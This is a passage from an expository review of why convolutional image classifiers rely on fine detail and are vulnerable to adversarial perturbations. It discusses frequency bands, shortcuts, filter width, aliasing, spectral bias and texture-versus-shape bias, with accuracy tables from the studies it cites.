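Wang and colleagues also tried to make CNNs more robust by reducing their sensitivity to fine detail, without retraining them. They added to every weight in each first-layer filter the sum of its eight neighbours, multiplied by a strength ρ. Where a neighbour fell outside the filter, they repeated the weight at the edge.

Smoothing suppresses the filters that respond most to fine detail, as a row of three weights shows. With ρ = 1, the filter [−1, 2, −1], which responds strongly to alternating pixels, becomes [0, 0, 0]. The averaging filter [1, 1, 1] becomes [3, 3, 3], so it still averages, but its output is three times as large.

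The researchers attacked the networks using projected gradient descent and gave the budgets as fractions of the brightness range. A budget of 0.03 is about 8/255.

| Network | Unaltered images | Attack at 0.03 | Attack at 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary, smoothed (ρ = 1) | 63.1% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 70.7% | 40.3% | 3.8% |
| Adversarially trained, smoothed (ρ = 1) | 63.8% | 33.7% | 13.1% |

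Smoothing raised the ordinary network's accuracy under the weaker attack from 0.3% to 8.6%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by more than 22 percentage points. The smoothed network is still almost completely vulnerable, since a network that gave every image the same label would get 10% under any attack. Adversarial training did far better on both measures. Smoothing the adversarially trained network helped only when the attack was much stronger than the one used in training.

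Wang and colleagues also noticed that adversarially trained networks tend to have smoother first-layer filters than ordinary ones, but they acknowledge that a network with smooth filters isn't necessarily robust. Some of the accuracy lost in the test may also be because the later layers had learned to work with the original filters.

### Different datasets, different bands

Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021) objected in *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* that earlier researchers had chosen their frequency cut-offs by eye. They divided the spectrum into bands of equal energy, five for small pictures and ten for larger ones. They then trained three families of CNN on normal pictures, removed one band at a time from the test pictures and measured how much accuracy fell.

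Which bands mattered most depended mainly on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, removing the third or fourth of the five bands did the most harm. On photographs of house numbers, it was the second or third. On larger photographs of animals and faces, lower bands tended to matter more. The choice of CNN changed the size of the losses but hardly changed which bands caused them, and depth made little difference. Abello and colleagues found no clear evidence for or against a high-frequency bias and thought "mid-frequency" better described what they saw. They thought such a bias was unlikely to explain all of the networks' brittleness.

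One measure used by Abello and colleagues does favour the frequency explanation. They divided each loss of accuracy by the mean squared change in the pixels, since an attacker wants the most damage for the least change. On every dataset, this ratio was highest in the middle or upper bands. But this result is partly due to how they defined energy. They added up the amplitudes of the waves rather than the squared amplitudes, so bands with equal "energy" did not have equal power. In large photographs, removing a fine band changed the pixels much less than removing a coarse one, which raised the ratio even where the loss of accuracy was small.

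Object detection, in which a network must locate objects as well as name them, seems to depend more on fine detail. Wang and colleagues tested a detector on 5,000 pictures and found that its precision score fell from 35.6% to 27.5% when they removed waves above 128 cycles, and to 10.7% when they kept only those waves. But in 1,684 of the pictures, the detector recognised some objects better without the fine detail.

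How much a network relies on fine detail also depends on the categories it must distinguish. *Plug, Play, and Fortify* (2026) reports that when the categories were closely related, strong blurring made accuracy collapse, whereas removing low frequencies reduced it only gradually. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that removing either the high or the low frequencies could change vision-language models' answers to questions about a picture.

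### Frequency shortcuts

Dividing the spectrum into broad bands can hide a network's dependence on a few scattered frequencies. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023), Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (a different group from the one that proposed the frequency explanation) looked for frequency shortcuts, which are small sets of frequencies that are enough for a network to recognise a class. They removed one frequency at a time from pictures of a class, ranked the frequencies by how much each removal raised the network's loss, and kept the top 5%.

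A CNN trained on ten ImageNet classes recognised 80% of the zebras from the remaining 5% of frequencies. When the researchers kept the same frequencies in pictures of other classes, the network classified 12% of them as zebras. It also confidently classified a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra. But shortcuts could be shapes as well as textures, and could include low frequencies as well as high ones. A vision transformer could use them too, recognising 92% of container ships from frequencies selected for a CNN.

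Three of the same researchers later developed a faster search that tests combinations of frequencies. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) found shortcuts in CNNs and transformers trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Most of these shortcuts corresponded to textures. One CNN recognised 66% of normal pictures of window screens, but 94% when the pictures kept only about 5% of their frequencies.

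When the researchers attacked the networks using the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 4/255, the networks were more accurate on classes with shortcuts than on the others. This is the opposite of what the frequency explanation implies, which is that classes with strong shortcuts should be easier to attack. The researchers suggest that small perturbations hardly disturb the textures on which these shortcuts depend. The classes may also have just been easier, since the networks were more accurate on them even without an attack. The fast gradient sign method is also a weak test, so the result doesn't establish that shortcuts protect a network.

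Networks can fail to use fine detail even where it would help them most. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines tasks in which texture largely determines the label, such as identifying fabrics, diseased tissue and types of ground. Networks trained for these tasks relied mostly on a few of the lowest frequencies. When the researchers removed those frequencies from both the training and test pictures, accuracy rose by up to 10%, because the networks then learned finer patterns that predicted the labels better.

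Removing the four lowest frequency components raised one CNN's accuracy at classifying types of ground from 69.0% to 76.8%, averaged over six training settings. Removing just the first, which holds only the average value of each colour channel, raised it to 76.0%, so much of this shortcut was overall brightness and colour, not coarse shape. In the same test on large pretrained models, DINOv2's accuracy rose slightly without the lowest frequencies and that of the larger DINOv3 hardly changed at first, but the accuracy of CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with text, dropped sharply.

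## Why convolutional networks come to use fine detail

Jo and Bengio's CNNs relied on different frequencies when they were trained on different pictures, so architecture alone can't determine how much fine detail a network uses. The training method may matter too. The best way to test each cause is to change only that cause and see whether the network responds to different frequencies. Comparing networks that are already trained gives weaker evidence, because they usually differ in several ways at once.

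### Why a narrow filter responds to many frequencies

Many CNN filters are only three pixels wide, which is too narrow to isolate one frequency. In a row of 32 pixels, a wave of 5 cycles and a wave of 6 cycles move out of step by a full cycle over the whole row, but by less than a tenth of a cycle over three pixels. A three-pixel filter therefore responds almost equally to both, while a filter as wide as the row can respond to one and not the other. By the Fourier uncertainty principle, the narrower a filter is in space, the more its response must spread across frequencies.

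A narrow filter lets some fine detail through even if it only averages pixels. In a row of 32 pixels, averaging three neighbouring pixels keeps 70% of the amplitude of a wave with 5 cycles, and a third of the amplitude of the finest wave, which has 16 cycles. Averaging all 32 pixels removes both waves.

But a filter with a wide spread can favour either coarse or fine detail. [½, ½] and [1, −1] are equally narrow, but the first favours coarse detail and the second favours fine detail, so the network's preference depends on which filters it learns. Stacking layers can strengthen either preference, because their factors multiply. Three [1, −1] filters in succession multiply the finest wave in a 224-pixel row by 8, and a wave of 7 cycles by only 0.008.

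### Which filters gradient descent selects

The mathematical theory starts with linear networks, which have no nonlinear steps between layers. Such a network computes a weighted sum of the pixels, however many layers it has, so a single list of weights β fully describes what it computes. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compares two ways of building β. In a fully connected network, every unit has its own weight for every unit in the layer before. In the paper's convolutional network, each filter is as wide as the whole input. Both networks can produce any β, and many different β would separate two classes of training images perfectly.

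Gradient descent, the standard training method, nevertheless leads the two networks to different solutions. The fully connected network approaches the β with the smallest l2 norm that keeps every training image a fixed distance on the correct side. The convolutional network with L layers tends towards a β with a small Σ|β̂ₖ|^(2/L), where β̂ₖ is the strength of wave k in β.

The exponent comes from the convolution theorem, by which the strength of a wave in β is the product of its strengths in the L layers. The smallest sum of squared weights that produces a wave of strength c is L · c^(2/L), reached when each layer contributes c^(1/L). With two layers, one wave of strength 1 requires a sum of 2, while four waves of strength ½ require 4, although both combinations have an l2 norm of 1. With four layers, the sums are 4 and 11.3. Training that favours small weights therefore favours a β made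 of few waves, and does so more strongly in deeper networks.

The theory doesn't determine whether those few waves are coarse or fine. Gunasekar and colleagues also warn that filters narrower than the input can change the result, and *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias* (2025) notes that earlier work had little success finding exact solutions for such filters, even with two layers. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) shows that a preference for few waves can even be protective. It makes two-layer linear convolutional networks as robust as a linear classifier can be when the limit on the perturbation applies to each wave instead of each pixel.

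### Changing the width of the filters

Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, proposed that narrow filters turn the preference for few waves into a preference for fine ones. In a theorem for linear networks, they use the uncertainty principle to argue that confining each filter to fewer pixels shifts more of β's energy to high frequencies. As stated, this can't hold for every filter. A full-width filter [1, −1, 1, −1, …] responds only to the finest wave, and cutting it down to [1, −1] makes it respond to coarser waves too. The argument fits filters that would otherwise respond mostly to coarse waves, so support for the proposal depends more on the experiments.

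Ortega Caro and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR-10, attacked them and measured the frequencies in the perturbations. Perturbations for CNNs with narrow filters contained more high-frequency energy than those for fully connected or full-width convolutional networks, especially when the CNNs were deep. The effect was much weaker in locally connected networks, whose filters are just as narrow but have different weights at each position in the image, so it seems to require applying the same narrow filter across the whole image. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with little useful fine detail, the type of network made no difference.

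In another experiment, Ortega Caro and colleagues trained linear networks on grey CIFAR-10 pictures and varied the filter width from 3 to 32 pixels. Networks with narrower filters had a larger share of high-frequency energy in their learned weights, and this effect was stronger in deeper networks. The experiment tests the effect of filter width directly, but only on the weights, not on attacks. Across the network types, the frequencies in the weights were only loosely related to those in the adversarial perturbations, with rank correlations from 0.24 to 0.50. The researchers explain that an attack needs only some of the features a network uses.

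They also hid a different artificial signal in the pictures of each class, in both the training and the test set. Linear networks classified 35% to 41% of normal pictures correctly, so much higher accuracy meant that a network had learned the signal. Those with three hidden layers scored as follows:

| Linear network | Signal in low frequencies | Signal in middle frequencies | Signal in high frequencies |
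|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100% | 46.4% | 41.2% |
| Locally connected | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Full-width convolution | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Narrow convolution | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |

The signal was a thousand times weaker in the high frequencies than in the low ones, so the columns can't be compared with each other. But within each of the last two columns, only the narrow-filter CNN made much use of the signal. It learned middle frequencies almost as well as high ones, so narrow filters make more than the finest part of the spectrum usable.

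Projected gradient descent fooled all the networks described so far on every image, regardless of filter width. This result could hide differences in how large a perturbation each network needs, but other tests don't show a consistent benefit from wide filters either. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) compared 64 combinations of filter sizes and found that larger filters did not generally improve robustness. They began to help noticeably with 128 × 128 images, but the paper still recommends 3 × 3 filters. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness*, found that a CNN with 31 × 31 filters withstood attacks better than a vision transformer and ResNet-50, but those networks differed in more than filter width.

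Convolution may also make networks more vulnerable to adversarial images for a reason unrelated to fine detail. Applying the same filter across the whole image helps a network classify an object the same way when it moves, a property called shift invariance. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (2021) proves that this property can bring images closer to the boundary between classes, and reports that reducing it made CNNs more robust on MNIST and a similar set of clothing images.

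### Convolutional networks and transformers

If narrow convolutions cause the bias, networks with hardly any convolution should have less of it. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained vision transformers that split CIFAR-10 pictures into patches 2, 4 or 8 pixels wide, and compared them with a CNN that they stopped training at a similar accuracy, about 80%. Adversarial perturbations for the transformers had more of their energy in low frequencies than those for the CNN. Smaller patches shifted the energy towards higher frequencies, as narrower filters do.

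Transformers and CNNs differ in many ways, so this comparison can't isolate convolution. The first layer of a vision transformer normally applies the same weights to every patch, which amounts to a convolution. A further experiment came closer to isolating convolution by giving each patch its own weights, and the perturbations moved to even lower frequencies. The attack still succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for every transformer.

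Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, found a similar difference by filtering adversarial images. They started with only the lowest frequencies of each image, which carry its coarse detail, and added higher ones step by step. On CIFAR-10, with only low frequencies present, CNNs classified adversarial images no less accurately than the originals. Their accuracy on adversarial images rose to about 40% as more of the picture became available, then fell to 0% as the finer part of the perturbation was added. Transformers were already 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate on adversarial images than on the originals when only low frequencies were present, and their accuracy on adversarial images also ended at 0%.

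Transformers are therefore vulnerable in a different frequency range from CNNs, but it isn't clear that they are less vulnerable. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) points out that early claims of their robustness often compared large, heavily pretrained transformers with smaller CNNs. It also describes attacks that slightly shift the positions of coarse waves and harm transformers more than CNNs. Shao and colleagues found that a shift towards low frequencies could not by itself explain gains in robustness.

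### Aliasing

CNNs usually shrink the image as it passes through their layers, often by keeping only every second value in each direction. This can turn a fine wave into a coarse one, an effect called aliasing. The table shows a wave with 1 cycle and a wave with 3 cycles in a row of eight pixels.

| Pixel | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cycle | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
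| 3 cycles | 1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | −1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |

Keeping pixels 0, 2, 4 and 6 gives 1, 0, −1, 0 in both cases, so the two waves are identical after this step. If a perturbation is the finest possible wave, alternating between +4/255 and −4/255 at each pixel, keeping every second pixel leaves +4/255 everywhere, which looks like a uniform increase in brightness. Blurring before shrinking prevents this by removing the waves that the smaller image can't represent.

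An attacker can exploit the effect by changing the pixels that will survive and using the discarded ones to hide the change. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether real attacks depend on it by reducing aliasing throughout the network. Their results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under projected gradient descent were as follows:

| Network | Unaltered images | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
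|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 11.7% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Input blurred | 90.8% | 29.7% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Aliasing reduced | 87.4% | 61.7% | 25.7% | 5.7% |
| Adversarially trained | 83.6% | 74.7% | 63.9% | 42.1% |

Reducing aliasing inside the network helped much more than blurring the picture, so the benefit didn't come only from removing fine detail at the start. But the benefit had almost disappeared at the usual budget of 8/255. Part of the gain also came from changing the step where ordinary networks set negative values to zero. The modified step let through at least 60% of the values, which makes the network closer to linear as well as reducing aliasing. On ResNet-50, blurring without this change was much less effective.

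*How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2021) provides evidence against aliasing as the main cause. In a CNN trained on ImageNet, aliasing affected about half of the frequency components just after each shrinking step. The proportion was almost the same for correctly and incorrectly classified images, and adversarial perturbations raised it only slightly. However, this measure only counts aliased components, and an attack could change their content without increasing their number. The paper also shows that a CNN can identify fine waves accurately despite aliasing, probably because its many filters retain different parts of the information.

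Other studies link aliasing to robustness but don't establish how much aliasing affects it. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022) reports that aliasing increased when a fast form of adversarial training suddenly failed, but this is only a correlation. In *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023), Grabinski and Keuper replaced the shrinking step with one designed to avoid aliasing and related distortions. This made networks more robust even without adversarial training, and accuracy on unaltered images stayed about the same or improved.

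### The order in which networks learn

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) reported in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* that networks tend to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. They trained a network to reproduce a curve made of ten sine waves, with 5 to 50 cycles. It matched the slow waves first, even when the fastest had ten times the amplitude of the slowest. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, observed the same order in CNNs learning CIFAR-10. These results seem at first to contradict the idea that networks favour fine detail.

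Xu and colleagues separate two meanings of "frequency", which removes the contradiction. Image frequency is spatial frequency, a property of a single picture. Response frequency is how rapidly the network's output varies as the pixel values change.

Suppose one function takes the average of the even-numbered pixels in a row and subtracts the average of the odd-numbered ones. Its output depends on the finest wave in the row and not on overall brightness, so it uses a high image frequency. But the output rises linearly with the strength of that wave, so its response frequency is very low. Suppose a second function switches between "cat" and "dog" with every 1/255 step in overall brightness. It does not depend on fine detail, but its response frequency is very high. Spectral bias makes the second function hard to learn, but not the first.

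Spectral bias may still discourage the use of fine detail indirectly, because fine waves are faint in photographs. If a fine wave has a sixteenth of the amplitude of a coarse one, the network's output must change sixteen times as steeply with the fine wave for the two to have equal influence. Consistent with this, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, changed the training labels according to the strength of particular waves in each picture. CIFAR-10 networks most readily learned the label changes that followed the coarse waves common in photographs. Spectral bias is therefore unlikely to cause a preference for fine detail.

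It also does not guarantee that a trained network's output varies slowly everywhere. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues gradually blended one picture into another and recorded the network's output along the way. As training went on, the output varied more slowly between pictures of the same class but more rapidly between pictures of different classes. Where the output varies rapidly, a small change to the pixels can have a large effect, whether that change is coarse or fine.

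Architecture also influences which functions are easy to learn. According to *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025), a CNN learns a rapidly varying function more easily when the function depends on a few neighbouring pixels than when it depends on many pixels across the picture. Fully connected networks show no such difference.

Changing the training method can alter the frequencies a CNN uses, even when the architecture and data stay the same. Lu (2025), in *Frequency Regularization*, trained a CNN on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay, a common technique that penalises large weights. Weight decay reduced the build-up of high-frequency energy in the filters more than threefold. The network did over 6% better on blurred pictures but was more sensitive to random noise across all frequencies.

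*Minor First, Major Last* (2026) tested another training method, sharpness-aware minimisation, which searches for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. In a two-layer linear CNN with 3 × 3 filters, this method moved the network's main frequency band from low to high as the researchers increased one setting. The setting had no such effect with plain gradient descent. But the pictures were artificial, and their high frequencies were stronger than their low ones, the reverse of natural photographs. The shift may therefore have depended on the strength of the patterns rather than their frequency.

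### Frequencies that separate the classes

The clearest interventions have changed the images. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measured the margin, which is the l2 size of the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. They measured it separately for small sets of waves, from coarse to fine. A small margin means that the network is sensitive to those waves.

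They first used artificial data with 100 dimensions, only one of which separated the two classes. The median margin was 2.5 along that dimension, but 102 within three dimensions chosen from the rest. The network had become sensitive to the dimension that separated the classes and largely insensitive to the others.

In real images, the pattern depended on the dataset. Networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins for coarse waves and large ones for fine waves, while margins on CIFAR-10 were more even. For an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, moving an image into another class therefore took a much larger change using only fine waves than using only coarse ones. A built-in preference for fine detail would produce the opposite result. But this test compared equally small sets of waves. A photograph contains many more fine waves than coarse ones, so an attack that combines them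 all may still make much of its change in fine detail.

To test whether the images caused these patterns, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every picture and trained new networks on the results. The swapped pictures looked meaningless to people but contained the same information. On MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins moved to the high frequencies, which now held the information that separated the classes. If the architecture or training method had fixed the pattern, it would not have moved. The new margins weren't an exact mirror image of the old ones, so the architecture or training method may also have some effect.

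They also removed the finer waves from CIFAR-10's training pictures. Networks trained on the filtered pictures became insensitive to fine perturbations but still classified 89.7% of normal test pictures correctly, about three percentage points fewer than before. Briefly training a network on the filtered pictures after it had learned from normal ones had the same effect. A network therefore loses its sensitivity to fine detail when further training no longer rewards it.

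But a network may not learn fine detail even when it is useful. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues built another artificial dataset in which a network could separate the classes by either a small, simple difference or a large, complicated pattern. When the simple difference was smaller than 0.2, the network almost ignored it and used the complicated pattern. The network switched abruptly to the simple difference when that difference was larger than 0.5.

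They think adversarial training exploits this sensitivity to small changes in the training data. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training added almost entirely coarse perturbations, yet the margins increased most for fine waves. The coarse perturbations had led the network to stop using fine detail.

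## Texture and shape as cues for recognition

Relying on texture is different from relying on fine detail. A texture can be coarse and fine detail can show shape, so a network could follow texture without depending on fine detail, or follow shape and depend on fine detail heavily. A common short version of the frequency explanation, that CNNs recognise objects by texture while people recognise them by shape, omits this distinction.

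### Coarse textures and sharp outlines

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, define texture and shape without reference to frequency. They define texture as a part of an image whose statistics are the same everywhere, such as a patch of fur. A picture crowded with bottles counts as a texture under this definition, though a single bottle does not. They define shape as the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including contours inside its outline.

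Wide stripes are a texture made mostly of coarse waves. If black and white stripes, each 16 pixels wide, cover a picture 224 pixels wide, the pattern repeats 7 times. Its strongest wave therefore has 7 cycles per image, and carries 81% of the pattern's power. The finer waves, at 21, 35, 49 cycles and so on, only sharpen the edges, so removing them blurs the stripes but leaves the texture.

A thin outline, by contrast, is a shape that depends on fine waves. A row of pixels crossing a one-pixel-wide line contains a single bright pixel, which is a sum of waves of every frequency at about equal strength. Keeping only the waves up to 14 cycles per image spreads the line over about 16 pixels and leaves it roughly an eighth as bright. Removing fine detail would therefore degrade a line drawing of a zebra more than the broad stripes on a zebra's flank.

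Some researchers don't distinguish texture from high frequency. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) counts "high-frequency local variations" as texture, along with repeated patterns. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) includes Navon figures, which are large letters built from small copies of another letter. It treats the large letter as the shape and the small ones as the texture, although the two differ only in size. Findings about "texture" from different papers therefore don't always concern the same property.

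### Pictures with conflicting cues

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the shape and the texture both belong to a cat, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which of them a network used. Geirhos and colleagues separated the two cues with style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another:

1. Feed a trained CNN a photograph of an object, such as a cat, and record how each filter in a deep layer responds at each position.
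2. Feed it a picture of a texture, such as elephant skin. For each pair of filters i and j, multiply their responses at every position p and add up the products: Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ Fᵢ(p)Fⱼ(p).
3. Adjust the pixels of a new picture until its responses resemble those from step 1 and its sums resemble those from step 2.

The sums capture which local patterns occur together but not where they occur. The new picture therefore has the texture of elephant skin everywhere, even in the background, while the responses from step 1 preserve the cat's contours.

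Geirhos and colleagues combined 160 objects with 48 textures from 16 categories to make 1,280 pictures, then left out the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category. They used only objects and textures that four CNNs had classified correctly before they were combined. Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and clicked on an icon for one of the 16 categories. The instructions did not mention shape or texture.

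Shape bias is the percentage of pictures that an observer labels by shape, counting only those it labels by either shape or texture. If a network labels 100 pictures by shape, 300 by texture and 200 as something else, its shape bias is 100 / (100 + 300), or 25%.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, a little below the 99% that Subramanian and colleagues reported. The four CNNs scored far lower: 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

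Geirhos and colleagues told another group of ten people to go by shape and a further ten to go by texture. The shape group answered almost exactly as the first group had. The texture group still showed a substantial shape bias, and the researchers concluded that people find shape extremely hard to ignore. The researchers also tried a simpler kind of conflict, filling an object's silhouette with another object's texture on a white background. The CNNs favoured texture less strongly in this test.

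### Recognition from small patches

CNNs might rely on texture simply because it is enough for the task. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested how well a network can classify images using only small regions. They modified ResNet-50 so that it could not relate distant parts of an image to one another. The resulting networks, called BagNets, compute the evidence for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes separately in every small patch, then average it over all the patches, so a patch's position does not affect the answer.

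A BagNet using patches 33 pixels wide ranked the correct class among its top five answers for 87.6% of pictures. With patches 17 pixels wide, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 92.9%. Most ImageNet pictures therefore contain enough local information for a network to classify them without using the arrangement of their parts.

Local information can include small shapes as well as texture. When Brendel and Bethge looked for the patches that counted most, they found flamingos' beaks, which are small shapes, as well as typewriter keys and, for a fish called the tench, the fingers of anglers holding up their catch. Local information can also be coarse. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a 33-pixel patch can hold a full cycle of a wave that repeats only 7 times across the image.

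Ordinary CNNs resemble BagNets to different degrees. Brendel and Bethge scrambled pictures with a method that keeps local patterns but destroys their overall arrangement. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the pictures very hard to recognise. The method matches statistics of a CNN's responses, much like step 2 of style transfer. It works poorly with ResNets, so this result can't be extended to them. In another test, parts of a picture more than about 30 pixels apart hardly affected each other's influence on VGG-16's answer. Distant parts interacted more in deeper and more accurate networks.

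Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, distinguished local from global shape more directly. They first tested VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16, on 40 silhouettes filled with the texture of another object, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. The network's first choice matched the shape in 5 cases and the texture in 4. It gave the texture's class a higher probability than the shape's in 23 of the 40 cases, but for man-made objects it favoured the shape in 14 out of 20. A later paper, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, summarises the result as classification by texture, which is too strong because the network usually recognised neither the texture nor the shape.

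VGG-19 and AlexNet also failed to recognise objects shown without their usual surfaces. Neither network ranked the correct label first for any of 20 glass figurines or 40 outline drawings, all of which people recognised easily. "Envelope" was VGG-19's first or second choice for 14 of the outlines, probably because envelopes and outline drawings both have thin dark lines on white. The unfamiliar surfaces may have caused these errors even if the networks could use shape in ordinary photographs.

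The last experiment avoids much of this problem because it started from silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly. It showed that these CNNs used shape, but only at the level of local contours. When Baker and colleagues scrambled the parts, human accuracy fell to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels as before. When the researchers altered the local contours and kept the overall shape, people had no difficulty, but the networks failed.

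### How training changes the preference

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the training pictures cause the preference for texture. They used style transfer to repaint every picture in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that surface patterns no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on this collection, called Stylized-ImageNet, had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% after ordinary training. BagNets could not make the same change, because stylising had removed most of the information available in small patches. With 9-pixel patches, a BagNet had the correct class in its top five for 70.0% of ordinary pictures but only 10.0% of stylised ones, even when trained on stylised pictures.

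The retrained ResNet-50 handled noise, low contrast and most other distortions better, but blur worse. On a standard set of corrupted pictures, its error score for out-of-focus blur rose from 74.7 to 88.8. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that the paintings had added fine detail and that the network had come to rely on sharp edges. The network had become both more sensitive to shape and more dependent on high frequencies, so a higher shape bias does not show that a network has stopped using fine detail.

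Hermann and colleagues found that CNNs don't inherently learn texture more easily than shape. When they trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images whose shape and texture indicated different classes, the networks learned to classify by shape about as easily as by texture. On Navon figures, where a large letter is the shape and the small letters that form it are the texture, the networks recognised the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

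Random cropping, a standard way of varying training pictures, is one cause of texture bias. Each time a picture comes up, the training program cuts out a random part, sometimes as little as 8% of the area, and enlarges it. A small crop may contain plenty of a dog's fur but only part of its outline. When Hermann and colleagues used central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

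Other changes to the pictures raised shape bias further. When each was applied alone to half of the training pictures, random colour changes raised it to 25.8%, blur to 25.2% and noise to 30.7%. Stronger versions of all three, together with larger crops and longer training, raised it to 62.2%. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 71.1%, but accuracy on sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5%. Blur removes fine detail, so its effect links texture bias to high frequencies, but the effect was fairly small.

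The training task also affected shape bias. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to judge how far a picture had been rotated, then trained only its last layers to name objects. Its shape bias was 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for the same architecture trained to name objects from the start. SimCLR, which trains a network to respond similarly to altered copies of the same picture, produced a shape bias of 37.0%. But a network trained to name objects in the same kinds of altered picture reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably mattered more than the task.

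Networks that classify images by texture may still represent shape. Hermann and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify shape or texture from the hidden layers of networks with standard ImageNet training. They tested them on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. From AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifiers identified the shape in 77.9% of these pictures and the texture in 65.6%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. In both networks, the layers after that contained less information about shape. The preference for texture in the networks' answers therefore comes partly from how the final layers use what earlier layers have extracted.

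### Weaknesses of the cue-conflict test

Burgert and colleagues raised three objections to how Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks. Style transfer copies colours and pieces of contour along with the texture. It also spreads the texture over the background, so the texture covers more of the picture than the object does. Finally, people answered by clicking icons that showed each category's outline, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

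Later evidence supports the first two objections. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes a version of the test with the background texture masked out. Masking increased the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images had increased it in others. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of style transfer copying object contours as part of the "texture". The effect of the icons is still unknown, because Burgert and colleagues used written labels in their own experiment but did not repeat the conflict test with them.

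Kim and colleagues also asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict pictures. Their answers were correct for 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures. Agreement between people (Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. This suggests another reason why people in the original experiment chose shape even when told to choose texture: they may not have known what the texture was.

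Shape bias is a ratio, so it also doesn't measure how often a network recognises shapes or textures. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The score can even rise with little improvement in recognising shape. In Hermann and colleagues' rotation task, ResNet-50's shape bias rose by about ten percentage points, mainly because the share of pictures it labelled by texture fell from 48.2% to 29.8%. The share it labelled by shape rose only from 13.5% to 14.2%.

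Measured shape bias also depends on which answers are allowed. When Kim and colleagues let CNNs choose from all the classes they had learned, the networks correctly named the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%, on average. When only the test's own categories counted, the averages were 20% and 30%. Shape's share of these correct answers, the shape bias, was therefore 16% in the first case and 40% in the second, for the same pictures.

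Researchers also combine the scores in different ways. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), for example, takes the median across categories instead of calculating one ratio for all pictures. Small differences between scores from different papers are therefore hard to interpret.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with a test of how much accuracy falls when a cue is weakened. They took 50 photographs from each of 16 categories and made four altered versions of each:

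- **Global shape:** cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffle the squares, each about 75 pixels wide.
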